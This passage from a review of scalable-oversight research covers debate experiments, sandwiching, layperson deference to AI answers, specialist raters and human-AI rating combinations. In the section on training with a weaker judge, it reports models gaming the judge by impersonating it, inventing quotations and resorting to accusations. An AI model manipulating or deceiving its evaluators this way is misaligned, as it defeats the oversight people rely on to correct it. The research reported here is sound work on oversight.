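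*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues that also found gains when the judge could not see the source text. It notes that the advantage weakens when the judge can see the text, and cites Parrish's experiments as further evidence. Every quotation gives the judge new information when the text is hidden, but a judge who has the text benefits only if the debate improves their reading of it. Michael's judges could also ask for further rounds, while Parrish's debates ended after one or two turns. Raters can usually see the whole output but lack the skill to find what is wrong with it, so the gains with hidden text may overstate how much debate would help them.

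In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used no hidden text and chose topics on which judges might already hold false beliefs. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers collected 507 judgments from non-experts in five experiments. In the main debate experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. Consultancy produced no significant change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

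The judges started below 50% partly because the researchers aimed for about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. Guessing at random would have raised their accuracy to 50%, so more than half of the gain could have come from judges losing confidence in their first answer. The consultancy group also started ten points higher and had fewer errors to correct. More importantly, 57.6% accuracy is far from reliable, since judges still chose the false statement more than four times in ten. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Even judgments made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence were right only 75% of the time.

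AI judges gained less. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Three small open models also got worse. All five larger judges started above 84%, probably because they had learned many of the facts in training, so they had little room to improve through debate.

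In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models look for the source of their disagreement instead of competing, and allowed either to change its answer. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason honestly, and debate is supposed to work without that assumption.

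### Debate as a training signal

Elasky and colleagues had a weaker AI judge a stronger one's work on programming and logic problems, and tested whether adding a critic made the verdicts more accurate for use in training. In three of five pairings of models, debate cut the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, which has no critic. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Letting the debaters answer each other gave no measurable improvement over the critic's first statement alone.

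Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, using maths problems with known answers. When the judge saw only the model's solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge. Early in training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and accuracy later declined. When the model also learned to criticise its own solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but it also kept accuracy near that peak, which matters because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

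The critic also exploited the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited its statements to 150 words, which also kept it from explaining subtle errors. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was attacking, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver rebut the critic restored much of the accuracy the weakened judge had lost, but the solver then resorted to capital letters and accusations against the critic.

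## Experts or laypeople with AI help

If a lab's raters cannot judge a model's work, the lab can hire specialists or give laypeople the kind of AI help that amplification and debate are meant to provide. Specialists are the obvious choice when they know more than the model. Researchers test AI help on laypeople mainly to prepare for tasks where no specialist knows more than the model.

### Sandwiching

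The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for such tests, called sandwiching, in 2021. In a sandwiching experiment, the model is more capable than laypeople but less capable than experts. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the design with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, but also outdated findings and uninformed social media posts, so its advice is unreliable by default. People without medical training try to get only sound advice from it, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. They might phrase the same question in many ways and accept only the answers the model gives consistently. Clinicians examine the results once the group is convinced that its method works.

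The clinicians play no earlier part because, if they corrected mistakes along the way, the experiment would show only that expert supervision works. The laypeople represent future experts, who will have nobody to consult. Today, researchers can find out where the laypeople went wrong, change the method and try again. Bowman and colleagues hope this will eventually produce methods that work the first time, without a final check.

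### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, far weaker than today's models. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Both tasks used multiple-choice questions with four options. One took exam questions from MMLU, which range from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept participants from reading the whole story.

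Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person's results from each task because that person scored too well without the model (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY), and a sandwiching experiment needs participants who lack something the model can provide.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
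| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than people working alone and beat the model's best score by about ten points. They still scored well below the experts, though the expert figures are only a rough guide. The MMLU figure is a guess at what a panel of specialists would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from readers without a time limit.

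On MMLU, participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic, and some asked about each option in a fresh conversation to see whether the answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

Bowman and colleagues do not consider this kind of chat good enough for supervising more capable systems. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked, an advantage a real supervisor would not have. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect practised the task. Leaving out the two best participants also made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless.

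Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, because they knew too little to check them. The researchers combined the participants' answers to each question, giving more weight to confident ones. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right, so about 16 were wrong.

### How much of the gain was deference?

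In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) offer a less encouraging explanation of the MMLU result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest without checking them.

Suppose people know a share k of the answers and guess among the four options otherwise. Their unaided score is then k + (1 − k)/4, which equals the observed 57.2% if k is about 43%. Now suppose they take the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right 57.2% of the time. Their score becomes:

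43% + (57% × 57.2%) ≈ 76%

The observed score was 75.4%. For QuALITY, the same steps give a k of about 31% and a score of about 72%, almost five points below the observed 76.8%. Participants could check the model's claims against the story, which may explain the difference.

The calculation assumes that people recognise which answers they know and are never wrong about them. It also assumes that the model is equally accurate on the questions people know and the ones they don't, which is doubtful because questions that are easy for people may be easier for the model too. If the model was right on 70% of the MMLU questions that people knew, it was right on only about 48% of the rest, and the predicted score drops to 70%. But people may have drawn better answers from the model than it gave when asked directly. If those answers were as accurate as the model's best method (65.6%), deferring would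 give about 80%. Deference could therefore account for the whole MMLU gain, but the calculation cannot establish that it did.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, reports that MMLU participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best when they did not consult the model at all. But people probably ask more about questions they find hard, so the longer conversations may not have caused the mistakes. On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no significant difference.

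If participants did mostly defer, the result is a poor guide to supervising stronger models. Under this strategy, people improve on the model only where they know the answer and the model gets it wrong, which is about 18% of questions in the MMLU calculation. They could not improve on a model that correctly answered every question they could.

### Can people tell when the AI is wrong?

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that few participants could answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or medicine, and the constructed language Lojban. Each had two options, and the model's own answer was right 75% of the time.

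In one study, 192 people recruited online could question a GPT-3.5 model as they liked. Their accuracy rose from 55% beforehand to 71% afterwards, but they would have done better by accepting the model's own answers. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on questions the model got wrong.

Short conversations with paid strangers may not be a fair test, so in their main study the researchers gave 106 freelancers more time and better pay. Each freelancer worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

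Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and so concluded that it must be right. The lists may have helped so little because they were poor. Specialists who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the points were likely to lead a layperson towards the correct answer.

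Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them, with scores of 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main study. The group was too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, GPT-4's answer apparently added little to what the main study's participants could find by searching the web.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got a better result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose questions so that the AI answered exactly 60% correctly. The 20 participants who also read the AI's explanations answered 72.5% correctly. These participants accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers but replaced only 47.5% of its wrong answers with the right one. No other form of support did as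 well, including explanations written by experts.

A careful reader can check an explanation of an LSAT question step by step because the question contains everything needed to answer it, but a layperson cannot check a claim about surgery that way. The study also had no LSAT group without AI, so some participants may have corrected errors because they could solve the questions themselves. On visual puzzles, the rate of corrected errors was lowest with AI explanations, at 16.2%, though the differences between forms of support were not statistically significant.

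Some of the debate experiments produced clearer gains, but they compared debate with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues think a fairer comparison is a model that argues for the answer it considers right. They know of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method outperformed such a model.

### Hiring specialists

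AI companies have meanwhile turned to specialists. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 people from the team that labels and rates data for its chatbot, Grok. The company was cutting back on generalist "tutors" and planned to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. In 2026, specialists also earn money by grading AI outputs and writing the grading criteria.

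In GPQA, experts got almost twice as many questions right as skilled people from other fields, which is a reason to use expert raters. A lab can reuse a specialist's knowledge by turning it into written criteria. If a physician specifies that an answer about chest pain must say when to call an ambulance, a layperson can check for it. But the criteria cover only the errors that the specialist thought of.

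Specialists are expensive, and each is an expert in only a narrow field. In mathematics, AI can already produce more work than they can easily check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, leaving roughly 400 without one. Even when a computer confirms a proof, someone has to check that the formal statement it proves matches the result stated in the manuscript.

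Most fields have nothing like a proof checker. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make more advanced AI safe. They focus on tasks with no clear criteria for success, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Experts may disagree about such tasks, and whole fields can be wrong, as 19th-century physicists were about the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light.

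One of these tasks is to decide what a body of research shows as a whole. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong (invented figures, for illustration). If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, the theory has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten conclusions are wrong if it is. Then the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. An expert who checks each paper separately could approve all ten and greatly underestimate the risk.

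Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder for experts to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval makes some errors hard to spot. AI agents also make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers may not think to look for. Eventually, the agents may rely on arguments that no person can follow.

Splitting up the work may not solve this either. Debate and amplification depend on a person being able to answer each small question correctly, but Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree on some of these questions. They suggest testing new methods on tasks that experts can judge and laypeople cannot, as in sandwiching. Labs would still need experts to provide the correct answers, even if laypeople did most of the rating.

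### Combining human and AI ratings

A lab can also give each item to whichever rater is more likely to judge it correctly. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried this with fact-checking. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) describes their set-up as a kind of sandwich, in which the AI was better at fact-checking than the human raters but worse than the experts.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI rater with laypeople on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the share of matching verdicts served as its confidence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several laypeople.

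The AI was much less reliable when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people decided only about one sentence in seven. It may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers used the same sentences to choose the 62% cut-off, which was one of the best-performing.

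Giving the human raters AI help raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3%, but only some kinds of help worked. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, and did better when they saw only the search results and relevant quotations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI, which could cancel out the benefit of involving them. The best form of help may also change over time. As raters gained practice, even the quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

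*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that Jain also led, had less success. It collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive answers. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time and a Claude Sonnet model 65.3%. On 12.7% of items the people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

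The researchers could not find a reliable way to choose between the two sources. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and raters, and even the best selection rule for each combination did slightly worse on average than the better source alone. Choosing by confidence had worked for fact-checking, but it did not work for this wider range of tasks.

People were a less useful check on the model when they had AI help. Without it, they were right on 36.7% of the items that the model got wrong. When they saw three possible answers from the model, each with a short explanation, this fell to 20.6%. They did better on the items that the model got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, and a lab that looked only at that figure would miss the loss. These comparisons between conditions don't prove cause and effect, but they fit the pattern of deference in the earlier studies.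 People working with CriticGPT did help, by removing some of its false alarms.

### Value judgments

Relying on specialists also affects whose values a model learns. An oncologist who rates answers about cancer treatment judges how much a drug is likely to extend a patient's life, but may also judge whether the extra months are worth the side effects. The model then learns the oncologist's view of that trade-off along with the medical knowledge. If AI help let laypeople judge the medical facts, a lab could recruit raters from the general public and leave the trade-off to them.

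The evidence on deference makes this less promising, since laypeople may adopt the AI's values along with its facts. A lab could instead have specialists check the facts and ask the public only about the trade-off. Sandwiching can test how well laypeople judge the facts, but not how well they judge the trade-off. Two people can disagree about whether a few more months are worth the side effects without either being mistaken, so experts can't provide a correct answer to compare laypeople's answers with.
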